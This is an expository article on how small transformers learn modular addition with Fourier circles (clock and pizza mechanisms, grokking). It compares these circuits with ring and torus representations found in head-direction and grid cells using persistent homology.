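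The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads, an MLP of 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers, for a total of roughly 227,000 weights. Its input was the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the team read the answer at the equals sign. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), someone discovered it after going on vacation and forgetting to stop a training run.

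### Five circles

Nanda and colleagues began with the embedding, the table in which the model looks up a vector for each number. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern across the numbers 0 to 112 into waves that complete from 1 to 56 whole cycles over that range. Only six of these 56 frequencies were strong, and later parts of the model made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

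Each of the five is a Fourier feature. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113, so the period is 113/k. Each frequency arranges the same 113 numbers in a different order around the circle. With k = 14, the period is about 8.07 and consecutive numbers lie 44.6° apart, so the nearest neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, not 1 and 112.

The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the MLP then form products of these terms, which combine as

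cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This is the rotation formula from the weekday example, with b setting the angle of the rotation. Finally, the model gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest when c is the correct sum. Computing the score takes only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights in the output layer.

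### Five plus four, modulo seven

A smaller modulus shows the arithmetic. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2, and start with frequency 1, so that each step is 51.4°. The number 5 sits at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The number 4 sits at 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The products give

cos(9w) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(9w) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

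A cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 belong to the angle 102.9°, which is two steps round the circle.

On this one circle, the scores fall off just as they did for the weekdays. Adding the scores from the other two frequencies separates the answers much better:

| Frequency | Answer 2 | Answers 1 and 3 | Answers 0 and 4 | Answers 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
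| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each frequency has its own near miss, but only the right answer scores highly at all three.

The effect matters more with 113 numbers, because on any single circle the best wrong answer scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. If the five frequencies in Nanda's model count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59, at a distance of 16 from the right one. Five of the 56 possible circles are therefore enough to give a wide margin.

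### Testing the account by removing parts

Periodic weights could be a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues checked whether the model's answers depend on them. The matrix that converts the MLP's 512 activations into 113 scores relies almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies w. Along those directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines of a single frequency and their products explained over 85% of the variance.

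The team then removed frequencies from the final scores and measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer less probability. Removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing any other single frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly interference. When the team deleted the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

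They also replaced the activations of the 433 specialised neurons with the fitted formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. This is stronger evidence than steering experiments usually give. The formulas reproduce the values the neurons take on real inputs, so the test avoids the problem Che and Li found with oversized steering vectors.

### How a network multiplies

The trigonometric identities require products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), but most of a transformer only adds. Attention is an exception because it multiplies the information from each token by a weight that depends on the tokens. In Nanda's model, two of the four heads produced approximate products of sines and cosines at a single frequency, while the other two made the embeddings larger.

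The MLP can also multiply, although less directly. Each of its neurons adds up its inputs and applies a ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. The squaring function is easier to analyse and has a similar effect. Suppose a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is an offset, or phase, that differs between neurons. Squaring this total gives two squared terms and the cross term

2 cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b))

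So a neuron that only adds and then bends the result contains a wave in a + b, with its phase doubled.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network without attention on addition modulo 23. Each of its 512 neurons had a single frequency, and the phase of its output weights was twice the phase of its input weights. When they replaced the trained network's ReLU with squaring or the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100%. With a linear or cubic function, it dropped to about 4%, the same as guessing. Squaring and the absolute value treat positive and negative inputs alike. A ReLU averages its input with the input's absolute value, so the network had been relying on the absolute value.

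The doubled phase lets the neurons correct one another. Multiplying the neuron's wave by its output weight, cos(wc + 2φ), gives

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)

The left-hand term is the required score and is the same for every phase. The other term depends on the phase φ and sums to zero across neurons if their phases are spread evenly around the circle, just as baseline firing cancels in a population vector. He and colleagues describe this as majority voting, because each neuron's signal has a different bias and the biases cancel in the sum.

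The cancellation is incomplete. He and colleagues proved that, even with every frequency and phase represented, each sum a + b leaves false peaks at a + a and b + b, half as high as the true peak. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, these fall on 3 and 1. The false peaks arise because the signal's strength depends on how far apart a and b are.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) first drew attention to that dependence on distance in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like Nanda's model. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention layer could only add the embeddings together. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two kinds used the circles differently.

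They gave the name "clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which multiplies the terms for a and b to turn one angle by the other. In the "pizza" method, the network averages the two points instead. The average of two points on a circle of radius 1 is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average of two numbers' positions on the circle lies inside it. The averages for all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices like a pizza. Modulo 7, the average for 5 + 4 lies at 231.4° and 0.90 from the centre. The average for 0 + 2, which has the same answer, lies on the opposite side, at 51.4° and 0.62 from the centre. Doubling either angle gives 102.9°, the position of 2. The network therefore has to double the angle and discard which side of the centre the point is on, which requires only an absolute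 value.

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. An odd modulus has no exact opposites but still has weak pairs: modulo 7, the average for 3 + 6 is only 0.22 from the centre. The scores show this weakness as an extra factor:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

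Zhong and colleagues tested for the factor by reducing each model's embedding to a single circle. In the constant-attention model, accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, and the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In the ordinary model, accuracy did not depend on a − b. Using several circles restores most of the lost accuracy, because two numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. The constant-attention model got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, and the ordinary model needed only three to get every sum right.

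The team also proposed two measures for sorting models automatically. The first is how similarly a score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses are the same if the network averages the embeddings, but generally differ if it multiplies them. This similarity was 99% in the constant-attention model and 33% in the ordinary one. The second measure, distance irrelevance, is low when the score for the right answer depends on a − b. It was 0.17 in the constant-attention model and 0.85 in the ordinary one. As the team varied the width of the models and the strength of attention, the models switched sharply between the two methods. Some used neither, and placed their numbers on lines or more complicated curves.

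### Comparing hundreds of trained circuits

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that clocks and pizzas are mostly the same thing. They examined the total input to each MLP neuron before the ReLU. Earlier work had found that in the first layer this input is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

with one phase for each number. The two phases determine the shape that a group of neurons with the same frequency can trace. If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the group receives only cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These two quantities fill a disc, which is the pizza. If the phases vary independently, the group keeps all four sines and cosines, which trace a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for a and another for b. The disc is a flattened projection of the torus. Neither case produces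 the clock's circle, on which the two angles have already merged into one.

The team then checked which case occurs in practice. They trained 703 networks, again on addition modulo 59 (703 is the total according to the main text, but the number per architecture according to an appendix). There were four architectures: the two kinds of transformer and two networks without attention, one that added the embeddings and one that concatenated them. For each neuron, the team recorded the pair of numbers that activated it most. If the phases are equal, this pair should lie on the line a = b, and for most neurons in both transformers it lay on or near that line. A standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.03 between the two transformers and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and the concatenating network, whose neurons were spread widely.

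Another test used persistent homology, which finds loops and holes in a cloud of points and measures the range of scales over which each persists. A disc has no loops, a circle has one, and a torus has two and encloses a hollow space. In networks with one, two and three layers, the first layer of both transformers mostly formed a disc, and later stages formed a disc or a circle. The side-by-side network went from a torus to a circle. The method has trouble detecting small holes, and when the team checked some of the apparent discs in the final scores by hand, each was a ring with a small hole. The team also analysed the clock and pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two principal components captured over 99% of the variance in a group's inputs, and the plots showed nearly identical discs.

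Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all four architectures compute the same map from a torus to a circle in different ways, and that the clock does not occur naturally. The evidence for a shared first-layer shape is strong, but that shape alone does not fully support their conclusion. Zhong's test of how the two embeddings affect a score still separates the transformers clearly, at 0.77 by the same kind of statistical measure. According to an appendix, a few neurons in the ordinary transformers also already receive a wave in a + b, so attention does some multiplying before the MLP.

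Part of the disagreement may come from where each team measured. Nanda and colleagues found products in the neurons' activations after the ReLU, and a ReLU creates products from a plain sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured before the ReLU, where those products do not yet exist.

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sums modulo 59 in which a letter could stand for a number, as in b = 17 followed by b + 19. The model had ordinary attention, but its attention layers only fetched the two numbers and added their vectors. The MLP then computed the answer from the result. Given only the sum of the two fetched vectors, the MLP answered 99.94% of all pairs correctly. The model learned sums of plain numbers first, and it reused the same MLP once it could look up letters.

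Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found the opposite case in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. Their image-generating transformer added modulo 23 and drew the answer as a letter from A to W. Its attention weights and the values they multiply each carried sines and cosines of single numbers. Products of these already dominated the input to the MLP, before any nonlinearity there, in the combinations that the trigonometric identities require. The clock uses the same order of operations, so it can arise in a trained network, even if not in the architectures that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied. The two names probably describe the ends of a range, and a network's place in it depends on how much of the multiplication attention does before the MLP.

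### How the circles form during training

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished model used, so they could look for them earlier in training. They computed a restricted loss, which keeps only those frequencies in the scores, and an excluded loss, which removes them. For the first 1,400 passes, the model memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose even on the training pairs, so the model was coming to depend on the circles. Most of the circular mechanism had formed before test loss suddenly fell and accuracy jumped. That happened in the next phase, as weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers.

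*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures explain a jump after it happens, but Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when one would come.

*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) tries using persistent homology to look for circular structure without knowing the frequencies in advance. In a transformer learning addition modulo 197, one loop became distinctly more persistent than all the others as the model began to generalise.

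The choice of frequencies appears to depend on chance. He et al. analysed training from small random weights and found that all frequencies grow together inside each neuron, but at different rates. The one that starts with large weights and well-matched input and output phases grows fastest and dominates the neuron. Their simple network ended up using all 11 possible frequencies across its neurons, whereas transformers keep only a few. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared single runs on addition modulo 97 and found 98.5% of the embedding's energy in five frequencies in a transformer, against about 75% in networks without attention. One of the transformer's five frequencies was 0, which is a constant, so its embedding placed the numbers on four circles.

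He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, but not exactly the same ones as Nanda. In Nanda's transformer, the total size of the weights was already falling while the circles formed. In the simpler network, the weights kept growing during the first stage of generalisation, while weight decay pruned the losing frequencies from each neuron. The role of weight decay may therefore depend on the architecture or the training settings.

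Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) show in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that the training loss reveals little about this process. They trained ten one-layer transformers on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. As accuracy on unseen pairs rose, the training loss went up by a median of 33%, yet the models got every training pair right at every check. Over the same period, the share of variation in the final vector that depended only on a + b increased by about 80 percentage points. The loss rose because the set-up slowly shrank the scale of the model's outputs. With a fixed scale, the loss fell. When the models got half of the unseen pairs right, the final vector carried between 7 and 13 of the 56 frequencies. A separate readout that used only the eight strongest reached that accuracy about 700 updates before the model did, which again indicates that the circles formed before the behaviour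 appeared.

These measurements don't explain why training favours sines and cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) looks for the reason in the statistics of the training pairs, and other work has tried to find it by proving results about the best possible networks.

### One large rotation or many small ones

A ring attractor and a modular-addition transformer both turn addition into movement around a circle. The transformer receives two angles and combines them in one pass, while the attractor already holds one angle and receives a speed, which it adds up over time. To compute 5 + 4 modulo 7, the ring described by Noorman and colleagues would start with its bump at 257.1° and move it another 205.7°. At 72° per second, that would take 2.9 seconds. Adding 2 instead of 4 would take half as long, whereas the transformer does the same amount of computation for every pair.

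The mathematics is closely related. For a small turn δ, in radians, the cosine identity reduces to

cos(ψ + δ) ≈ cos ψ − δ sin ψ

A ring attractor needs only an approximation that holds for small rotations, because its bump of activity never moves far at once. Its sine-shaped weights supply this approximation. The transformer has to rotate by any angle in a single step, so it has to multiply cos(wb) and sin(wb) each by both of a's coordinates on the circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa).

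Multiplication is difficult for neurons too, and the fly's P-EN neurons, like the MLP, use a sum followed by a threshold in place of a product. But the fly's turning signal has no preferred angle, so the fly needs its two offset groups. In the transformer, the second number is also represented as an angle, and the computation is spread across neurons with many different phases.

The ring attractor corrects the height of its bump but not the angle. The averaging step in a transformer does not correct the size of its signal, which shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite, so the model has to rely on its other circles. Errors in angle usually don't last, because the model picks the whole number with the highest score, and small errors don't change which number that is. If that answer becomes an input to another sum, the embedding table puts it back at its exact position. The head-direction model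 by Zhao and colleagues needed a separate procedure to do this.

This difference helps explain why the transformer uses several circles when a compass has one. An animal can still find its way if its heading is off by 3°. On a circle of 113 numbers, neighbouring numbers are 3.2° apart, so an error of that size gives the wrong answer.

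## Finding a ring in recorded brain activity

Nanda and colleagues knew which two numbers their transformer was adding, so they could look for activations that were periodic in those numbers. Neuroscientists often don't know what the cells they record represent. If they suspect, for example, that the cells represent head direction, they can plot each cell's firing against the measured angle of the head, but the plot can't reveal a second variable that nobody tracked. It also doesn't help while the animal is asleep, because its head hardly moves.

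Another approach is to find the shape of the activity first and then work out what it represents. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) did this with recordings from seven mice as they foraged in an open arena and slept. The recordings came from the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, which contains many head-direction cells. The team included every recorded thalamic cell, whether or not it responded to head direction. The sessions that allowed good decoding had between 9 and 50 recorded neurons, out of several thousand in the nucleus.

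### From spikes to a loop

The team divided each recording into short time bins and calculated each cell's firing rate in every bin. Each bin gives one point in a space with one axis per cell, so half an hour of recording gives a cloud of thousands of points. At least five quantities varied as the mice foraged: two position coordinates, running speed, turning speed and heading. If the cells' firing depended on heading alone, the points would form a closed curve, blurred by noise, whereas if it depended on several of these quantities, they would spread over a surface or fill a volume.

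PCA often failed to show a ring in these recordings because the ring bent through many dimensions. Chaudhuri and colleagues used Isomap instead and found a single crumpled ring. Isomap measures the distance between two points by stepping from neighbour to neighbour, then lays the points out in fewer dimensions while changing those distances as little as possible.

A ring in a plot could be an accident of the layout, so the team also used persistent homology. If the data points were the twelve hour marks on a clock face of radius 1, this method would draw an edge between every two marks within a distance r of each other and fill in every triangle that has all three edges. When r reaches 0.52, each mark connects to its neighbours, forming a loop with an empty middle. As r grows, triangles fill in around the rim, but the middle stays empty until r reaches 1.73, when 12, 4 and 8 form a triangle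 that covers the centre. The loop lasts from 0.52 to 1.73, and researchers draw this range as a bar. Accidental gaps between noisy points also create loops, but these usually fill in soon after they appear, so a long bar is evidence of a real loop.

Small changes to the clock show how imperfect data can hide a ring:

| Points | Loop appears at | Loop fills in at | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
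| All twelve hours | 0.52 | 1.73 | 1.21 |
| One hour missing | 1.00 | 1.73 | 0.73 |
| Two neighbouring hours missing | 1.41 | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| Three neighbouring hours missing | never | – | 0 |
| All twelve, plus one point at the centre | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

If an animal rarely faces one part of the room, the bar shrinks or disappears, even though the circuit may be perfectly circular. A single stray point in the middle of the ring removes more than half of the bar. For noisy recordings, Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore added a step that discards the 20% of points with the fewest close neighbours.

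The full set, called a barcode, also includes bars for separate pieces and enclosed cavities. A ring has one piece, one loop and no cavity. In one awake mouse, a single loop lasted from about 16 to 43 on the team's distance scale, far longer than any other, and no cavity persisted. The activity of the mouse's cells varied mainly in one way, even though its behaviour varied in at least five.

### Turning the ring into an angle

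Persistent homology establishes that there is a loop, but not where each moment's activity lies on it. Chaudhuri and colleagues found the position by fitting a curve, or spline, through the cloud. They usually placed 12 anchor points in dense parts of the cloud and joined them with straight segments into a closed curve. They then moved the anchors to minimise the total distance from the data to the curve, multiplied by the curve's length. The second factor discourages needless bends. Finally, they chose an arbitrary starting point and measured distance along the curve. If the whole curve has length S, a point at distance s along it has the angle

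α = 360° × s/S

Spline parameterization for unsupervised decoding (SPUD) decodes a moment of activity as the angle of the nearest point on the curve. The procedure is unsupervised because it does not use measured headings.

The zero point and direction of travel around the ring are arbitrary, so the team matched them to the camera's record before comparing the angles, without stretching or squeezing any part of the ring. In the best recordings, the decoded angle followed the measured one closely. The root-mean-square error was below 0.5 radians (about 29°) in three of the seven mice, and the team limited most of its later analyses to these three. Tuning curves calculated from α alone accounted for 71% of the variance in the usual tuning curves.

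The decoded angle, α, also explained the cells' firing better than the measured heading did. In one session, accounting for the measured heading left 25% of the shared variation between cells unexplained, while accounting for α left 6%. This may be because an animal's internal sense of direction can be wrong, and a camera records only its actual heading. But the comparison is biased towards α, because the team calculated α from the spikes of the same cells whose firing it was used to explain.

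The equal spacing along the ring is a separate result. SPUD derives α only from distances between patterns of activity, so its match with heading means that equal turns of the head move the activity by roughly equal distances. A circuit that adds up turns needs this property, because otherwise the same turning signal would change the represented heading by different amounts at different headings. However, cells with similar tuning curves and evenly spread preferred headings would also produce equal spacing without adding up turns. Chaudhuri and colleagues do not treat the ring and its spacing as sufficient evidence for an attractor.

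*Quantifying the distribution of feature values over data represented in arbitrary dimensional spaces* criticizes the study for showing its ring in an Isomap layout without testing for it in the original space. The criticism is fair for the barcode, which the study's team usually computed after reducing the data to ten dimensions. But the team also fitted the spline directly to the full set of firing rates. This was slightly more accurate in two of the three mice with good decoding, although the fitting sometimes failed.

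### Angles from least squares

In *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates*, De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson (2009) developed a second way to get an angle from a loop, without fitting a curve. It uses persistent cohomology, which is closely related to persistent homology and produces the same barcode, but also gives a number for each edge between points.

The number n(ab) counts the full turns that the angle makes along the edge from a to b. These counts must add up to 0 around every filled triangle and to 1 around the hole. On the clock, with edges only between neighbours, the edge from 11 to 12 can have a count of 1 and every other edge a count of 0. These counts describe the loop correctly but give a useless angle, because all twelve marks have the same value and the whole turn happens between 11 and 12.

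The next step spreads out the turn. Each point a receives a value f(a), in turns, and a least-squares calculation chooses the values that minimise

Σ [n(ab) + f(b) − f(a)]²

over all the edges. Around the clock, the terms in brackets add up to 1 whatever the values of f, and the sum of their squares is smallest when all twelve are equal. Each step is then a twelfth of a turn, so the marks lie 30° apart, as they should. The whole-number part of f makes no difference, and the remainder is the point's angle. Finding the loop does not by itself fix these angles: as *Density-Robust Spherical Coordinates from Persistent Cohomology* (2026) explains, other ways of spreading the same turn would give different ones.

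Least squares weights all edges equally, which distorts the angles when the data are uneven. Suppose the animal often faced most directions, so that ten edges cross each of eleven steps around the clock, but only one edge crosses the twelfth. The calculation then stretches the twelfth step to 171° and squeezes the others to 17° each, because stretching one edge adds less to the sum of squares than stretching 110.

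Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017), in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, encountered uneven sampling in recordings from the same seven mice, including recordings from the postsubiculum. They reduced the problem by giving more weight to edges in parts of the loop with few points. *Circular Coordinates for Density-Robust Analysis* (2023) also addresses uneven sampling. SPUD is less vulnerable to it because it measures length along a curve, but it still needs enough points to locate the curve.

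Rybakken and colleagues used their weighted version to recover an angle that matched head direction well. In one mouse, they found 90 moments, lasting about two seconds on average, when the decoded angle explained the firing better than the tracked heading did. The mismatch varied with the mouse's place in the box, so random drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The surroundings may have distorted the mouse's sense of direction, the cells may follow something close to head direction, such as gaze, or the camera tracking may have been inaccurate.

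Chaudhuri and colleagues then subtracted the firing that the decoded angle could explain and searched the remainder. They found no second loop, but some structure related to running speed remained. They suspect that this came from the postsubicular cells, since the thalamic cells showed little structure beyond the ring.

An analyst can also select the wrong loop. De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson tested their method on 400 noisy points around a circle. The loop with the long bar gave almost exactly the true angle, while one with a short bar gave a coordinate that reflected a small gap in the data. In a histogram, the angles from the true loop were evenly spread, while those from the false one were bunched.

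The researchers could check the angle decoded from these mice against a camera's record, but in an unfamiliar brain area, there is no such record to show what the angle represents. Grande and Meila (2026), in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, propose a way to choose among candidate explanations of a circle. Yoon, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the topology of neural manifolds across populations*, instead match loops between two systems, using the similarities within and between them. They simulated visual cells responding to a video of a striped patch whose orientation and two position coordinates were all circular. The method matched all three loops in the cells' activity to the right features of the video. They also found that only the orientation loop carried over to a second population, and that none carried over to a third, which responded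 to direction of motion.

### What sleep adds

A ring in recordings from an awake animal may simply reflect the input. De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson found such a ring without any neural circuit, in 657 images of a coloured cube turning about one axis. The activity of head-direction cells would likewise form a ring if each cell responded separately to a head-direction signal, even if the cells had no connections with one another.

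Sleep removes most sensory input. If sensory input alone kept the cells in order, then without it cells with opposite preferred directions could fire together, and the activity would leave the ring. Chaudhuri and colleagues examined REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements, and found one long bar for a loop in the barcode. When plotted together, the sleeping and waking rings were almost identical. Something inside the brain must therefore keep the cells in order.

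*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports a ring with one hole in published recordings of the thalamus and postsubiculum, during both waking and REM sleep. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* uses the ring of activity in the postsubiculum to track an internal direction that drifts during REM sleep.

Finding the ring in sleep does not show which part of the brain generates it. A ring attractor elsewhere could drive the thalamic cells, and Chaudhuri and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the dynamics are confined to the anterior thalamus or depend on loops through other areas.

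They did, however, look for signs of attractor dynamics in how activity moved during REM sleep. The size of each change did not depend on the current angle, and across ten sessions the activity spent roughly equal time at all angles, with no sign of the favoured headings that a badly tuned ring would have. The team also averaged the movements in small regions of the activity space. On the ring, movements in the two directions largely cancelled, while off the ring the average movement was larger and tended to point back towards it, as it would in an attractor.

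Measurement noise could produce some of that return. Firing rates estimated from a few spikes are noisy, so if one estimate falls off the ring by chance, the next will usually be closer, whatever the circuit does. The team compared the result with a control that randomly reassigned the movements to different points, but this control would remove the effect of noise along with any real attraction. The evidence for a return to the ring is therefore weaker than the evidence that the ring persists in sleep.

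In REM sleep, the circuit probably receives random signals along the same route that carries turning signals in waking life. While the mice were awake, the squared change in angle along the ring at first grew with the square of time, as it does when a head turns steadily. In REM sleep it grew in proportion to time, as in a random walk. In one mouse, the rate was 1.1 radians² per second, so the angle typically changed by about 27° in 0.2 seconds. This was 20 to 50 times the rate that a matched attractor model predicted if each neuron had independent noise. In a network of N neurons, only about 1/N of the variance of such noise acts along the ring, and the rest pushes activity off it. Adding noise to the model's turning signal reproduced the faster drift.

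During non-REM sleep, the long loop disappeared from the barcode, and the points formed a cone whose rim overlapped the waking ring. Position around the cone still gave a direction, and distance from the tip gave the overall firing rate. In this stage of sleep, activity rises and falls slowly across the whole population. When the cells go quiet together, their points move towards the middle and fill the hole, much as the extra point does on the clock. If the general input to an attractor model weakens, the bump likewise shrinks but keeps its angle.

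The missing bar therefore does not mean the cells have lost their order. Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, later recovered a ring from head-direction cells in non-REM sleep, using a different method to select points before computing the barcode.

### The torus in grid cells

Grid cells provide a further test, because they represent position with a code that repeats in two directions. Each cell fires at many places in an arena, which form a regular triangular lattice. The cells belong to groups called modules, and the lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation but different offsets. If a rat walks along one axis of the lattice, the module's joint activity returns to its starting pattern after one spacing. The same happens along another axis, so the activity should trace a torus.

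For *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022), Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues recorded thousands of cells in three rats with dense silicon probes and identified six modules of grid cells. After excluding grid cells that also responded to head direction, they had 65 to 149 cells per module in the open arena. They reduced each module's activity to six principal components and computed barcodes. All six modules had the long bars expected of a torus, one for a single piece, two for loops and one for a cavity. As a control, they shifted each cell's spikes in time by a random amount, which preserves the cell's own rhythm but breaks its coordination with the others. None of 1,000 shifted versions had bars as long. They call this test a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not yet well established.

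Other shapes can have the same barcode as a torus. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* explains that the barcode is enough to identify a torus when the data come from a surface with two distinct sides and no edges or singular points. Gardner and colleagues also checked the shape by calculating an angle for each of the two loops. When they plotted the angles across the arena, the values repeated along axes 60° apart, as the triangular lattice requires. Most cells fired in a single patch of the torus, although each fired in many places in the arena.

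In five of the six modules, a cell's firing in the open arena depended more closely on position on the torus than on position in the room. The team decoded position on the torus without the cell under test, which avoids the advantage that α had in the head-direction study. On a track shaped like a wagon wheel, the firing lattices of individual cells became irregular, but the torus remained and each cell still fired at the same position on it.

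Unlike heading, which is already circular, the floor of an arena is not a torus, so the grid cells cannot have copied the shape from their surroundings. But the torus could still come from patterned input, because some feedforward models produce the grid pattern from signals passed forward by other cells, without an attractor. Recordings during sleep help to separate these explanations. The torus appeared in five of the six modules in REM sleep and in four in slow-wave sleep, the deep part of non-REM sleep, and the cells kept their relative places. In the hippocampus, which the feedforward models use as a source of input, the groups of cells that fire together change under the same conditions. Gardner and colleagues conclude that only the attractor models predict a torus that stays the same, although feedforward input may also contribute.

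In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) used real data and a simple model, and found that neural oscillations are key to making the torus appear. Shifting spikes by up to about 100 milliseconds had little effect on the torus, though. The barcode therefore depends on when each cell fires as well as where, and an account based only on fixed connections may be incomplete.

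A torus can also appear when an animal moves in only one dimension. Hermansen and colleagues analysed recordings from mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed. In one dataset, the activity of 211 cells traced a torus both on the wheel and in an open arena, and each cell kept its place on the torus. In another, mice ran along a virtual track. The researchers grouped cells by the timing of their firing, without using position, and again found tori, including in the dark. The position represented on the torus moved mostly in one direction but eventually covered the whole surface. Its alignment with the track sometimes drifted, and when the visual contrast dropped, the alignment disappeared until the contrast returned. The torus was therefore more stable than its alignment with the track, and a researcher who looked only for cells that fired at fixed places on the track could have missed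 it.

### When the shape does not appear

Simulations can show how much data these methods need, because the true shape is known in advance. In *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021) simulated grid-cell activity along the path of a real rat. With at least 100 seconds of data, about 20 ideal cells were enough to find the torus reliably. With noise typical of the cortex, about 80 were needed, and Kang and colleagues expect that real recordings may need many more. A ring has one dimension fewer than a torus, which explains why a few dozen head-direction cells can be enough.

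When Kang and colleagues made the simulated cells differ too much in the spacing or shape of their firing patterns, the method failed no matter how many cells they added, because each new cell contributed more irregularity than information about the torus. Randomly mixing the signals of several grid cells made little difference. The torus is in the cells' joint activity, so the method can still detect it when the recorded channels do not correspond to single cells.

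Mixing different kinds of cell is a more serious problem. In the simulations, the torus remained visible as long as there were fewer than two unrelated cells for every grid cell. A balanced mixture of grid cells and head-direction cells showed all three expected loops, but an unbalanced mixture showed only the shape of the larger group.

Gardner and colleagues had the same problem with one module during slow-wave sleep. The activity of all 111 of its grid cells showed no torus, but the activity of the 69 that fired in bursts did. Another module had no clear torus in either stage of sleep, and they suspected that its 72 cells were too few. Hermansen and colleagues found no recognisable shape when they plotted the activity of 483 grid cells from one of Gardner's rats, but the activity of a cluster of 75 of those cells had three loops, one for head direction and two for position.

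The result also depends on how the data are processed before the barcode is computed. Rybakken and colleagues smoothed spikes over one second in their first pass and reduced each recording to 100 representative points. Gardner and colleagues smoothed the waking data over 50 milliseconds, kept the 15,000 most active moments and reduced those to 1,200. Keeping the active moments helps in slow-wave sleep because it leaves out silent periods that would otherwise fill a hole. He, Tuerhong and colleagues (2026) note in *CANNs* that the field has no widely adopted tools for this work, and they offer a package that combines barcodes, shuffled controls and angle decoding.

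PCA can create misleading shapes of its own. If researchers keep too few components, a bent ring may cross itself in the projection and appear to have an extra loop, as Rybakken and colleagues warn. PCA can also bend a line. Suppose that cells represent position x along a corridor, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, and that the similarity between two patterns of activity depends only on the distance between the positions. The first two principal components are then roughly proportional to cos(πx) and cos(2πx). Because

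cos(2πx) = 2 cos²(πx) − 1

a plot of one component against the other turns the straight corridor into a horseshoe. With noise, the open end can be hard to see, and the horseshoe may pass for a ring. A slow drift in the recording has the same effect, with time in place of position, and smoothing the spikes makes neighbouring moments still more alike.

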